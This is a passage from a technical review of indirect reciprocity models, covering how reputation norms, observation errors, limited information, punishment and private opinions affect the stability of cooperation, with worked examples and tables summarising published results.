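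Shunning shows why a modeller should check the rate of helping as well as stability. Discriminators are stable under it, as Nakamura and Masuda also note, but they help only half the time. An agent who becomes bad by mistake can recover by helping a good recipient, but good agents become bad just by meeting a bad recipient. The stability conditions depend only on how much helping changes a reputation, and can hold at very different levels of cooperation.

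Okada's own analysis follows mixtures of discriminators, defectors and unconditional cooperators under replicator dynamics. At b = 3, c = 1 and error rates of 1%, stern judging had a stable cooperative state under public assessment, but image scoring did not. Stern judging lost this state when observers formed their own opinions. Okada also tried leaving a donor's reputation unchanged after a refusal to help a good recipient, which failed under public assessment. The first condition explains this failure, because a good donor who refuses a good recipient stays good and so gains nothing by helping.

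### When errors are common

Earlier characterisations of stable norms mostly covered fully cooperative populations in which errors are very rare. Glynatsi and colleagues cover any error rate, any level of cooperation, and assessment rules that assign reputations with probabilities between 0 and 1. If an agent's new reputation also depends on its old one, the same comparison applies to each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputations, but Δv may differ from b.

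They consider three kinds of error. Observers may assign the wrong reputation (with probability μ), intended help may fail (μₑ), and observers may mistake a refusal for help (ε). For both simple standing and stern judging, discriminators are stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If each error occurs 10% of the time, the benefit must be at least about 1.54 times the cost. The ratio in the running example is 3, well above this minimum.

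The two rules have the same threshold, which is surprising because stern judging has often done best in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because it penalises deviations more heavily. In the example above, a donor who helps a bad recipient loses only the cost of helping, 1, under simple standing, but loses 3.7 under stern judging because its reputation also suffers. When they compared each norm with all 15 alternative action rules, rivals on average fell further behind under stern judging. In a finite population, a larger gap makes it harder for a rival to spread by chance, an effect the threshold alone doesn't capture.

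Of the leading eight norms, staying tolerates errors best. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed this norm, under which observers do not judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. A bad donor who meets another bad agent therefore stays bad, whereas under simple standing it could become good again by refusing to help. Bad reputations last longer under staying, which makes a good one more valuable. When the only errors are wrong assessments, made 10% of the time, the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues gives a minimum b/c of 1.14 for staying and 1.25 for both simple standing and stern judging.

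Too much leniency has the opposite effect. Sixteen further norms let a bad donor regain a good reputation even when it refuses a good recipient. An agent with a bad reputation then misses out on b but saves c, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. These norms are stable only if b > 2c.

Glynatsi and colleagues published code with their paper that others can use to check an implementation. Their method covers only two-valued reputations, and it tests a population with one norm against rare deviants, so it can't rule out that a mixture of strategies sustains cooperation.

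### Mixtures that keep image scoring alive

In *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) defend image scoring on this ground. They accept that discriminators aren't evolutionarily stable under it, but ask whether discriminators and unconditional cooperators can together keep defectors out. With errors and constant visibility, the two groups can't, because their mixture settles at a point where defectors do equally well. They find the same result if discriminators refuse to help strangers, or if strategies make errors at different rates.

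The tie can disappear if agents learn about more of the others as they age. Brandt and Sigmund took this idea from a model by Mohtashemi and Mui (2003), in which a recipient gains the donor's acquaintances along with the help. Discriminators then refuse more often late in life, when they have less future help to lose. Discriminating therefore reduces their payoff less, so their share rises further before unconditional cooperators do equally well. At that higher share, defectors do worse than both.

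In Brandt and Sigmund's equations, the mixture settles at a share of discriminators of

d = c/(bs(1 − ε)),

where ε is again the chance that intended help fails, as in the previous section. To find s, take an agent's visibility one round earlier, counting it as zero in the first round, and average over all rounds. Suppose that agents live for ten rounds, b = 3, c = 1 and help fails 10% of the time.

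| Visibility over a lifetime | Share of discriminators in the mixture | Share below which defectors do better than unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.8 | 51% | 51% |
| Rises steadily from 0.6 to 1 | 53% | 51% |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 93% | 82% |

If acquaintance grows moderately, the margin is less than two percentage points, and drift could easily cross it in a small population. Stronger growth widens the margin but requires nearly everyone to discriminate.

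The result also depends on how agents' lives end. Brandt and Sigmund require only that few agents live for a single round, but their equations imply a stricter condition. If agents always have the same chance w of another round, an old agent risks as much future help by refusing as a young one does. Then s equals wq, where q is the average visibility, and the tie with defectors returns. Adding growing acquaintance to the usual model, in which w is constant, therefore brings no benefit.

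In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) lets donors help anyone in their group, or nobody. Most models instead pair each donor with a random recipient, so a donor can avoid helping a defector only by refusing to help. With partner choice, a discriminator can pass over a defector and help someone else, which avoids lowering its own score. In Roberts's model, random pairing led to cycles of cooperation and defection, while partner choice led to almost full cooperation. Whether image scoring is workable therefore depends partly on whether donors can choose whom to help.

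### Forgiving some refusals

Observers could also keep image scoring but overlook some refusals. In one version, generous scoring, they overlook each refusal at random, with probability 1 − c/b if they make no mistakes (two thirds in the running example). Helping then improves the donor's reputation by exactly enough to offset c. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers, because every strategy earns the same against them. Discriminators no longer lose by refusing defectors, but defectors do equally well and can spread by drift.

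In a 2011 paper, Ulrich Berger studied a tolerant version of discrimination, in which donors see two of the recipient's past acts and refuse to help only if both were refusals. The analysis included only these tolerant discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors. Berger and Grüne extended it to any number of observed acts and any limit on the refusals a donor will accept.

Take two observed acts, and let 10% of intended help fail. If the population helps at rate p, a donor sees two refusals with probability (1 − p)², so the next rate of helping is

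0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)²).

This settles at p = 0.889, just below the maximum of 0.9. Under the same conditions, donors who look at a single act end up never helping. The next table compares tolerant discriminators with rare newcomers, for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Strategy | Gives help | Receives help | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses after two observed refusals (the population) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 1.778 |
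| Always helps | 90.0% | 89.1% | 1.773 |
| Refuses after one or two observed refusals | 71.1% | 82.5% | 1.764 |
| Never helps | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All three newcomers do worse than tolerant discriminators, which are therefore evolutionarily stable against them. An occasional refusal does little harm to an agent whose other acts were helpful, while a defector has no helpful acts to offset its refusals. Unconditional cooperators help a little more often than the population does, but the extra help they receive in return doesn't make up for the extra help they give.

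With these settings, the tolerant rule is stable if c/b lies between 0.19 and 0.36. When donors observe more acts, Berger and Grüne find such a range for every limit except zero refusals. The lower c/b is, the more tolerant the stable strategy. In the gaps between these ranges, a mixture of two neighbouring strategies can be stable. If donors see five acts, the most tolerant discriminators can be stable even when nearly 80% of intended help fails, though only a few per cent of donors then manage to help.

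The result depends heavily on which newcomers the model allows. Berger and Grüne include only strategies that set a limit on observed refusals. Suppose an agent follows the tolerant rule but refuses one in twelve of the times it would otherwise help. By the same formula, it gives help 81.5% of the time, receives it 86.9% of the time and earns 1.793, more than the population's 1.778. A modeller who uses tolerant scoring should therefore include strategies that sometimes refuse at random. The lead over unconditional cooperators is also only 0.005 per round, too small to withstand much drift in a small population.

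### What observers have to know

Theorists call a rule first-order if observers need only the donor's act, second-order if they also need the recipient's reputation, and third-order if they need the donor's previous reputation as well.

| Assessment rule | Order | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | First | Whether the donor helped in its last act |
| Tolerant image scoring | First | Whether the donor helped in each of several acts |
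| Simple standing, stern judging, shunning | Second | The donor's last act and the recipient's reputation at the time |
| Standing, staying | Third | The same, plus the donor's previous reputation |

Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among the leading eight. In a program with public assessment, even a third-order rule needs only one stored value per agent, so the extra information is easy to supply. Real observers may have to work much harder. To judge Ben's refusal, they must know whether Dev was bad, which depends on whether Uma was good when Dev refused her, which in turn depends on whom she had helped. Brandt and Sigmund point out that gossip can spare observers this work but also makes errors and manipulation more likely. Berger and Grüne cite a 2013 finding by Suzuki and Kimura that if passing on reputations lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, agents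 do better to leave that work to others, and cooperation breaks down.

Observers can sometimes judge a refusal without tracing the whole chain of earlier acts. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) do without reputations and tell each donor only whether the recipient helped in its last interaction and whether the agent it helped or refused had helped just before. The four possible records allow 16 strategies, which compete under replicator dynamics with errors. Cooperation is stable in only two cases. When the donor loses little relative to what the recipient gains, unconditional cooperators coexist with agents who refuse only those who refused a helper. When the donor loses relatively more, two other strategies join them, one of which is ordinary discrimination by the last act. Agents who use the second piece of information are present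 in both cases, so cooperation in this model requires some context for the recipient's last act, but only from one step back.

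## Choosing what goes unseen: the act or the record

Most of the stability conditions in the previous section assume that observers see every act and that donors can read every record. Modellers use terms like "limited visibility" or "incomplete information" for relaxing either assumption. Kim and Murase compared the two cases and found that the conditions for cooperation stay the same when observers miss some acts but become stricter when donors cannot read some records.

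### When acts go unseen

Suppose that observers see each act with probability z, and that an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Lowering z then has two effects that exactly offset each other. Helping is less likely to affect the donor's reputation, but any effect lasts longer because later acts are also less likely to be seen.

This example again uses b = 3 and c = 1, with simple standing or stern judging as the assessment rule. Everyone discriminates, errors are very rare and there is always another round. If observers see every act, a reputation lasts for an average of one turn as recipient before the agent's next act replaces it, so a good one is worth 3. If observers see only half of all acts, each act has a 50% chance of affecting the donor's reputation, but a seen act affects it until the next seen act, an average of two turns as recipient. A good reputation is then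 worth 6, so the expected benefit of an act that would earn one is still 3.

| Share of acts seen (z) | Turns as recipient that a reputation lasts | Worth of a good reputation | Expected gain from helping a good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

When z = 0.1, nine in ten of a defector's refusals go unpunished, but the tenth loses it ten benefits. The share of agents with a good reputation also settles at the same level as before, but takes longer to get there. Kim and Murase prove that the cancellation holds for third-order rules too, and write that z "only changes the time scale of the game".

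The argument needs agents who live long enough for the slower clock not to matter. If there is another round only with probability w, the average number of turns that a reputation lasts becomes w/(2 − 2w + wz), which equals the earlier w/(2 − w) when z = 1. Multiplying by zb and comparing with c gives a minimum for z:

z > 2c/[(b − c)(L − 1)],

where L is the average number of rounds in a life. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1/(L − 1). Observers must therefore see more than 11% of acts if agents live for ten rounds on average, but only about 1% if they live for a hundred. A modeller who lowers z in a simulation with short lives will see cooperation fall, and should try longer lives before blaming the missing observations.

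The cancellation also depends on public assessment. When observers hold their own opinions, seeing fewer acts makes them disagree more, which can make cooperation break down.

### When records cannot be read

In the other version, observers judge every act, but the donor sees the recipient's record only with probability q. Discriminators help recipients whose record they can't see.

An agent with a good reputation then receives b whenever it meets a discriminator, whether or not the donor can read its record. An agent with a bad reputation receives b only when its record is unreadable, which happens with probability 1 − q. The difference between the two is

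b − (1 − q)b = qb,

so helping pays if

qb > c.

With a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, a good reputation is worth 1.5 at q = 0.5 but only 0.9 at q = 0.3, which is less than the cost of helping. To make up for that cost, the benefit must be at least 1/q times as large, which is twice the cost at q = 0.5 and ten times the cost at q = 0.1.

Nothing offsets the loss here. If a donor can't see an agent's good record, the record doesn't affect that encounter, and the agent's next act still replaces it at the usual time.

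This is the same condition as q > c/b, which Nowak and Sigmund derived in 1998 for very long lives. Under image scoring, this condition kept out defectors but left discriminators exposed to drift. With an assessment rule that excuses refusals to bad recipients, the same condition makes discriminators evolutionarily stable, provided that observers also condemn donors who refuse unknown recipients.

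Unreadable records can even raise the rate of helping. In the earlier example, a population of discriminators under shunning helps only half the time. If a fifth of records are unreadable, the same population helps 86% of the time. Agents with a bad reputation can then redeem themselves by helping recipients whose records are unreadable, even if everyone around them has a bad reputation.

### What punishment adds, and its price

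If a bad reputation has too little effect because donors often can't read it, one remedy is to make it worse to have. Kim and Murase let a donor punish: it pays α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Donors still help good and unknown recipients, but they punish bad ones rather than merely refusing them. The gap between a good and a bad reputation grows from b to b + β, and a cooperative norm is stable if

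q(b + β) > max(c, α).

The left side has to exceed α as well as c because donors would rather refuse to help a bad recipient, which doesn't reduce their payoff, than punish one, which does. Observers must therefore assign a bad reputation to donors who merely refuse, even though simple standing treats that refusal as justified.

If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by half as much as helping would (α = 0.5) and lowers the target's payoff by 4 (β = 4), the minimum visibility falls from 33% to 14% when b = 3 and c = 1.

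In the limit of very rare errors, everyone has a good reputation, so nobody is punished and the average payoff is b − c, the same as under full cooperation without punishment. If observers assign the wrong reputation 5% of the time, some agents are punished by mistake, but at q = 0.25 donors rarely read an incorrect record. The average loss to punishment is about 0.06 per round if every agent takes both roles. The average payoff is 1.92, whereas without punishment it would have fallen to 0.

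Punishment lowers payoffs much more when bad reputations are common. Suppose that donors can read every record but observers often assign the wrong reputation. Ordinary discrimination is stable while the error rate is below 33%, and punishment raises this limit to 43%. But above 31%, so many innocent agents have a bad reputation that a population that punishes earns less than 0, which is what a population of defectors earns. Punishment therefore adds stability only at error rates where the population would be better off if everyone defected.

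Kim and Murase use this contrast to reconcile two earlier findings that concern different faults in the information. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak reported in 2009 that punishment helps only in a narrow range of conditions, whereas *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) found it useful when observers have trouble detecting refusals.

| What goes wrong | Condition for stable discrimination | Is punishment worth adding? |
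|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, and the old reputation stands | b > c | Not needed |
| The recipient's record is unreadable | qb > c | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help, at rate ε | (1 − ε)b > c | Yes |
| Observers assign the wrong reputation, at rate μ | (1 − 2μ)b > c | No |
| Intended help fails, at rate μₑ | (1 − μₑ)b > c | No |

Punishment works where the fault lets defectors slip through, and does harm where the fault gives cooperative agents a bad reputation.

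### When the donor can read a record and the observer cannot

Kim and Murase took the idea of an unreadable record from Nakamura and Masuda's *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*. Nakamura and Masuda had noticed that earlier models let donors be ignorant of the recipient's reputation but gave observers either complete knowledge of it or none. The same individuals act as donors at some times and observers at others, so they should sometimes be ignorant in both roles.

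Nakamura and Masuda combined all 8 action rules for good, bad and unknown recipients with all 64 second-order assessment rules. When the donor and the observer either both see the recipient's record or both don't, three assessment rules sustain cooperation, each with the same action rule of helping good and unknown recipients and refusing bad ones. The three, which Nakamura and Masuda call suspicious, are versions of simple standing, stern judging and shunning that condemn anyone who refuses an unknown recipient. All three require q > c/b.

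Judging donors is more complicated if the donor and the observer have separate chances of reading the record. Suppose Ben knows about Dev's bad reputation and refuses to help, but the observer can't read Dev's record. The observer sees Ben refuse an unknown recipient, and will condemn him under a suspicious rule but give him the benefit of the doubt under a trustful one.

Under suspicious standing, Ben loses his good reputation with probability 1 − q if he refuses Dev, but keeps it if he helps. A good reputation is worth qb, so refusing is better only if (1 − q)qb < c. When b/c is too high for this to hold, unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators, because they never risk having a refusal misunderstood.

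Trustful rules remove this risk, but under them an observer who can't read the recipient's record also excuses real defectors. Helping a good recipient then improves the donor's reputation only with probability q, and the condition becomes q²b > c. The same reasoning gives the ranges of b/c in which discriminators are stable.

| Visibility q | Suspicious standing or shunning | Suspicious judging | Trustful rules |
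|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 to 6.25 | above 1.25 | above 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | above 2 | above 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 to 4.2 | 2.5 to 12.5 | above 6.25 |

With b/c = 3, suspicious rules still work at q = 0.4, but trustful ones need q above 0.58. Where both are stable, discriminators generally earn more under trustful standing, because fewer of them accidentally have a bad reputation.

A seventh rule also passed the test, although it never condemns a donor for refusing a recipient known to be good. It catches defectors only when they refuse unknown recipients, so it stops working if observers know too much. It requires b/c to exceed 1/[q(1 − q)], which is never below 4.

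A modeller must therefore set three probabilities: that the donor knows the recipient's reputation, that the observer knows it, and that the observer sees the act. The realistic pattern of ignorance depends on how information spreads. Donors and observers will tend to know the same things if a witness tells everyone or nobody, but they may not if gossip reaches only part of the group.

### Seeing a small sample of a partner's past

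People often have no reputation to go by, only a few of a partner's past acts. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) studied agents who see k randomly chosen past acts of each new partner before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both choose at the same time. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l.

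Whether cooperation can last depends on whether g or l is larger. In a defensive dilemma, l is larger, so an agent gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. The following tables show the agent's payoffs, first for a defensive dilemma with g = 1 and l = 3.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

In an offensive dilemma, g is larger, and defecting is most tempting against a cooperator. Here g = 2.3 and l = 1.7.

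| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1.7 |
| Agent defects | 3.3 | 0 |

Heller and Mohlin also add a very small share of committed agents, who follow fixed strategies, such as cooperating or defecting at random, regardless of payoff. Their presence means that agents differ, so a partner's past defections help predict what it will do next.

Universal defection is stable in both kinds of dilemma, however many acts agents see, because a clean record brings no reward when nearly everyone defects regardless of what they observe.

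In offensive dilemmas, only defection is stable. An agent gains most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate, which are those with the fewest defections on record. If it cooperates at all, it should do so with partners who have defected often. Defectors would then receive at least as much cooperation as anyone else while never giving any, so they would do better than everyone else. Heller and Mohlin prove this result for agents who respond only to what they see of the partner. If agents can also use their own history, full cooperation is still impossible.

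In defensive dilemmas, cooperation can last if agents see at least two acts. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no observed defections and defects against one who has two or more. After a single observed defection, some agents defect and others cooperate. If nobody reacted to a single defection, an agent could defect now and then with almost no consequences. If everybody reacted, each defection would provoke more than one further defection on average, and defection would spread through the population.

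The first payoff table shows how large the reacting group must be when agents see two acts and the committed agents choose at random. After seeing one defection, an agent can work out that its partner is a committed agent with probability 1/3 and will defect with probability 1/6. Defecting therefore yields an immediate gain of

3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3.

On average, two future partners will see this defection. Each partner who reacts turns a payoff of 1 into −3, so if a share x of agents react, the expected loss is 2 × 4 × x = 8x. Gain and loss balance when x = 1/6. If fewer agents react, those who do earn more than the rest and become more common. If more react, they earn less and become less common, so the share returns to one sixth.

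Seeing a single act is enough only if g is below 1. Some agents have to forgive a single defection, but from one observation they can't tell an occasional defector from a habitual one, so habitual defectors exploit their forgiveness.

The donation game falls exactly between the two types, because refusing saves c whatever the partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, dividing the payoffs by b − c gives g = l = 0.5. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is possible in this borderline case but only defection is evolutionarily stable. Because they allow any response to the sample, Berger and Grüne's tolerant discriminators are no longer stable.

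Cooperation returns if agents see the right kind of context. Heller and Mohlin compare four ways of observing a sample of at least two past encounters.

| What an agent sees of each sampled encounter | When full cooperation can be stable |
|---|---|
| The partner's act | g < l |
| Whether anyone defected, but not who | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Both agents' acts | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's act, but only if the other agent cooperated | Always |

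In the donation game, the condition g < (l + 1)/2 becomes b > 2c, which the running example satisfies. So agents who see both sides of two past encounters can sustain cooperation where agents who see only the partner's side can't.

Hiding how agents treat defectors works better than showing all of their behaviour, because agents can then defect against defectors without harming their records. This resembles the staying norm. A rating system could get a similar effect by leaving out a party's rating for any transaction in which the other party cheated, if the system could establish who cheated.

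### How much discriminators remember and whom they watch

A fixed q also leaves out how agents come to know one another. In *Indirect Reciprocity With Negative Assortment and Limited Information Can Promote Cooperation* (Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2018), discriminators build up their knowledge over ten rounds. In each round, each discriminator observes a fraction of the group and forms its own opinions by image scoring. It retains each opinion until the next round with a fixed probability, and it helps unknown recipients half the time.

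If a discriminator observes a given agent with probability p in each round and remembers with probability m, the chance that it has an opinion of that agent in round t is

mp × (1 − [m(1 − p)]^(t−1))/(1 − m(1 − p)).

Brush and colleagues held p at 0.3 and the benefit at ten times the cost, and varied memory. The middle column below shows the formula's result for the last round, ignoring small differences in who observes whom.

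| Chance of remembering (m) | Chance of being known in round 10 | Best stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | Only defectors |
| 0.6 | 31% | Cooperators and discriminators, no defectors |
| 1 | 96% | All three types together |

Defectors returned when discriminators had perfect memory. When discriminators know more, unconditional cooperators benefit because discriminators recognise their good behaviour, while discriminators themselves suffer more often for having refused someone. Unconditional cooperators therefore become a larger share of the population, until there are too few discriminators to keep defectors out. If discriminators also observe enough of the group, they can identify defectors reliably, and the defectors disappear again.

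This is a reason not to assume that more information always helps, but the evidence is narrow. Brush and colleagues report that the effect arises only if discriminators sometimes refuse to cooperate with strangers. It also relies on image scoring, and they leave more discerning assessment rules to future work.

All the outcomes in the table required agents to meet and observe their own type slightly less often than they would by chance. Brush and colleagues measure this with a factor that is 1 when encounters are random. At 0.93, an agent whose type makes up half the population meets its own type 48.2% of the time instead of 50%. In a comparison with better observation (p = 0.85, m = 0.95), the outcome depended on this factor. At 1, the three types cycled endlessly, and a large enough disturbance let defectors take over. At 0.98 the types settled into a stable mixture, and at 0.93 the defectors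 died out.

Avoiding one's own type usually harms cooperation, because defectors then meet more cooperators. But when discriminators are present, it also brings them more help from unconditional cooperators, so discriminators become common enough to keep defectors out. Cooperation can also become stable if discriminators mainly watch other discriminators. They then recognise and help one another more often, which also makes them common enough to keep defectors out. Longer games require less of either bias, and with infinitely many rounds any amount is enough.

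Such slight biases matter, which suggests that the three types earn nearly the same in this model. Another comparison, in which discriminators paid once, after ten rounds, for observing and remembering, also suggests this. When the payment was 0.005, compared with a cost of 1 for a single act of help, discriminators and unconditional cooperators kept defectors out. At 0.035 defectors coexisted with both, and at 0.065 defectors took over. A modeller who treats information as free may therefore leave out a small cost that decides the result.

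### Who reports what happened

Somebody has to supply the information. On a trading platform, often only the buyer knows whether the seller was honest, and writing a review takes time. Everyone benefits from reviews, so each buyer is tempted to let others write them.

In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018) make reporting a choice. After each encounter, the recipient can give up some payoff to report what the donor did, and the public then judges the donor. Donors can anticipate, with some errors, whether a recipient will report. An agent's strategy specifies whether, as a donor, it helps each of four kinds of recipient (good or bad, and likely to report or likely to stay silent) and whether, as a recipient, it reports. This makes 32 strategies. Fifty agents imitate those with higher payoffs, under each of the 16 possible second-order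 norms.

With b = 5, c = 1, a reporting cost of 0.1 and error rates of 1%, only stern judging and simple standing sustained much cooperation, and stern judging did best. Cooperation stayed below 20% under image scoring and shunning. Norms that differ only by swapping the labels good and bad count as the same. The leading eight, which were identified by a very different test, include only these two second-order norms.

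Cooperation lasted because donors helped only good recipients whom they expected to report. This gives recipients a reason to report, since not reporting would save them 0.1 but lose them help worth 5. If donors never help anyone, recipients gain nothing by reporting, and reporting dies out. Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when the payoff lost by reporting was a fifth of that lost by helping and donors misjudged recipients' intentions about 10% of the time.

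This arrangement can weaken once everyone reports. Donors then hardly ever meet a silent recipient, and donors who help even silent recipients do slightly better because they never refuse a reporter by mistake. If such donors become common, the reward for reporting shrinks. Santos and colleagues recommend that platforms make reviewing as easy as possible and display each user's past reviews so that others can see who reports. They assume that reports are truthful and leave lying for later work.

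In their model, if the recipient stays silent, the public assumes with probability ½ that the donor helped and judges the donor accordingly, rather than keeping the donor's old reputation or marking the donor as unknown. This removes the cancellation that Kim and Murase found, because an unseen act now replaces the old reputation with a random one. If the public learns of half of all acts and guesses the rest, helping a good recipient gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in the running example, compared with 3 if old reputations stand. The condition becomes zb > c, the same as for unreadable records. Anyone who reports a result for "unseen acts" should therefore also state how such acts affect the donor's reputation.

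## Handling observers who disagree

Under private assessment, observers who apply the same norm can still hold different opinions of the same agent. Small differences matter because observers can excuse a justified refusal only if they agree on whom a donor may refuse.

### The image matrix

Modellers keep these opinions in a table called the image matrix. Each row belongs to an observer and each column to an agent they judge, so the entry in Cora's row and Ada's column is Cora's opinion of Ada. A group of 100 needs 10,000 entries. Under public assessment, all entries in a column are the same, so 100 values are enough.

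In each encounter, the donor looks up its opinion of the recipient in its own row and decides whether to help. Every observer who sees the act then updates its own opinion of the donor. Under a second-order rule, this update depends on the observer's opinion of the recipient, which may differ from the donor's. If the code mistakenly uses the donor's opinion for every observer, it removes most of the disagreement, and the model will show far too much cooperation.

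### How one misread act divides a group

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cora, Dan and Eve all discriminate and use stern judging, under which donors should help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone, including themselves. Cora misreads the first act, and nobody makes another mistake.

| Encounter | What happens | Whose opinion changes | Bad opinions of others (out of 20) |
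|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada helps Ben | Cora thinks Ada refused, and considers her bad | 1 |
| 2 | Cora refuses Ada | The other four consider Ada good, so they now consider Cora bad | 5 |
| 3 | Dan helps Ada | Cora sees Dan help a bad agent, and considers him bad | 6 |
| 4 | Ben refuses Cora | Cora considers herself good, so she considers Ben bad | 7 |
| 5 | Eve helps Dan | Cora considers Dan bad, so she now considers Eve bad too | 8 |

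Cora now considers the other four bad, and they consider her bad. Eight of the 20 possible donor-recipient pairings end in a refusal, so the rate of helping has fallen from 100% to 60%, although every donor followed the norm.

The split is permanent unless someone makes another mistake. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Cora and the others disagree about everybody, so whatever one side does looks wrong to the other.

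Under simple standing, the same five encounters cause less disagreement. Help always earns a good reputation, so Cora keeps her good opinion of Dan and Eve. She still considers Ada and Ben bad, and the other four still consider her bad, but each bad opinion lasts only until the person it concerns next helps someone. One more act of help each by Ada, Ben and Cora restores full agreement.

Missing an act can have the same effect as misreading it. If Dev refuses Ada while Cora isn't looking, Cora may later help Dev, and under stern judging the others will condemn her for it.

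### How the leading eight fare

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all the leading eight norms this way in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. The donor and the recipient always learn of the donor's act. In the main runs, each other agent sees it with probability 0.9, and each agent who learns of it misreads it with probability 0.05.

They first held strategies fixed in a group of 90, split equally among unconditional cooperators, defectors and agents using one of the eight norms, and let opinions develop over two million encounters. They then let the same three strategies compete in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents tended to imitate those with higher payoffs and very rarely tried a strategy at random. In the table, the middle two columns of percentages come from the first test and the last column from the second.

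| Norm | A good donor who helps a bad recipient | Users of the norm considered good | Defectors considered good | Share of time the norm prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | stays good | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | becomes bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (simple standing) | stays good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | stays good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | becomes bad | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
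| L6 (stern judging) | becomes bad | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 (staying) | stays good | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (judging) | becomes bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Norms fail here in two ways. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, users of the norm often have a bad opinion of one another. These are the four norms that condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies this feature as the key factor in how fast a group recovers from a single disagreement. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that successful private norms have to approve of such help, because cooperators otherwise lose their good standing. People may also tend to approve of it, since participants in an experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (August 2025) consistently rated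 help favourably.

Under L3 to L6, defectors get good reputations too often. These norms make a bad agent good when it refuses to cooperate with another bad agent, so defectors restore one another's reputations, and do so more often as they become more common. Once defectors had taken over, L3 to L6 had less than a one in a thousand chance of spreading from a single agent.

How long a norm prevails can be a poor guide to how much agents help. L8 prevails half the time, but its users consider everyone bad and never help, so they do no better or worse than defectors under selection. L2 prevails 89% of the time, yet the average rate of helping rarely exceeded 65% in any run. L2 also prevails partly because it was tested against few competitors. For b between 1.5 and 5, it loses to a variant that differs only in that good donors who refuse to help bad recipients are judged bad.

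Helping was most common when agents tried random strategies more often, in 1% to 10% of updates. At these rates, L1 and L7 coexisted with unconditional cooperators for long periods. A modeller who simulates only the limit of rare mutation would miss these mixtures.

### Which norms can stay stable

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) works out the image matrix mathematically for large populations. All agents discriminate and see every act. Each may judge by any of the 16 second-order rules and independently assigns the wrong reputation with probability μ.

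Apart from the rule that condemns everybody, only simple standing and shunning can be evolutionarily stable. Simple standing keeps the rate of helping near 1 − 2μ, or 96% with 2% errors. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range and keeps helping near μ, about 2%. Stern judging is never stable, however rare the errors. Mistakes accumulate until half the others consider each agent good, even one who never helps, so a defector receives as much help as anyone while giving none.

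Simple standing passes this test, although it prevailed only 0.5% of the time in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to the criteria used. They test whether a population that already uses the norm can keep out rare newcomers, while a simulation with random drift also shows whether the norm can return after defectors have taken over.

Simple standing also has an upper limit on b/c, above which more generous agents invade. When errors are rare, discriminators give and receive help in a fraction 1 − 2μ of encounters. A fraction 1 − μ of the others consider an agent who always helps good. This agent therefore gains μb and loses 2μc relative to discriminators, so it does better if b > 2c. The running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, is over this limit.

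Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's most generous agents mean to approve of everyone but make the usual errors, so they refuse to help a share μ of recipients and lose reputation for it. With a 2% error rate, their update rule puts the limit for these agents at a b/c of about 14. How robust simple standing looks in the running example therefore depends on whether unconditional cooperators can misjudge people.

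### How much agreement a norm needs

Murase and Hilbe (2024) bring public and private models into one framework in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. They show that an observer's likely opinion of the recipient, given the donor's opinion, is enough to determine whether discriminating is the best way to act.

Let h_G be the probability that an observer considers the recipient good when the donor does, and h_B the probability that an observer considers the recipient good when the donor considers the recipient bad. Write Δ_G for how much more likely the donor is to get a good reputation by helping than by refusing if the observer considers the recipient good, and Δ_B for the same difference if the observer considers the recipient bad. For discriminators, Murase and Hilbe's conditions become

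b[h_G Δ_G + (1 − h_G)Δ_B] > c and

b[h_B Δ_G + (1 − h_B)Δ_B] < c.

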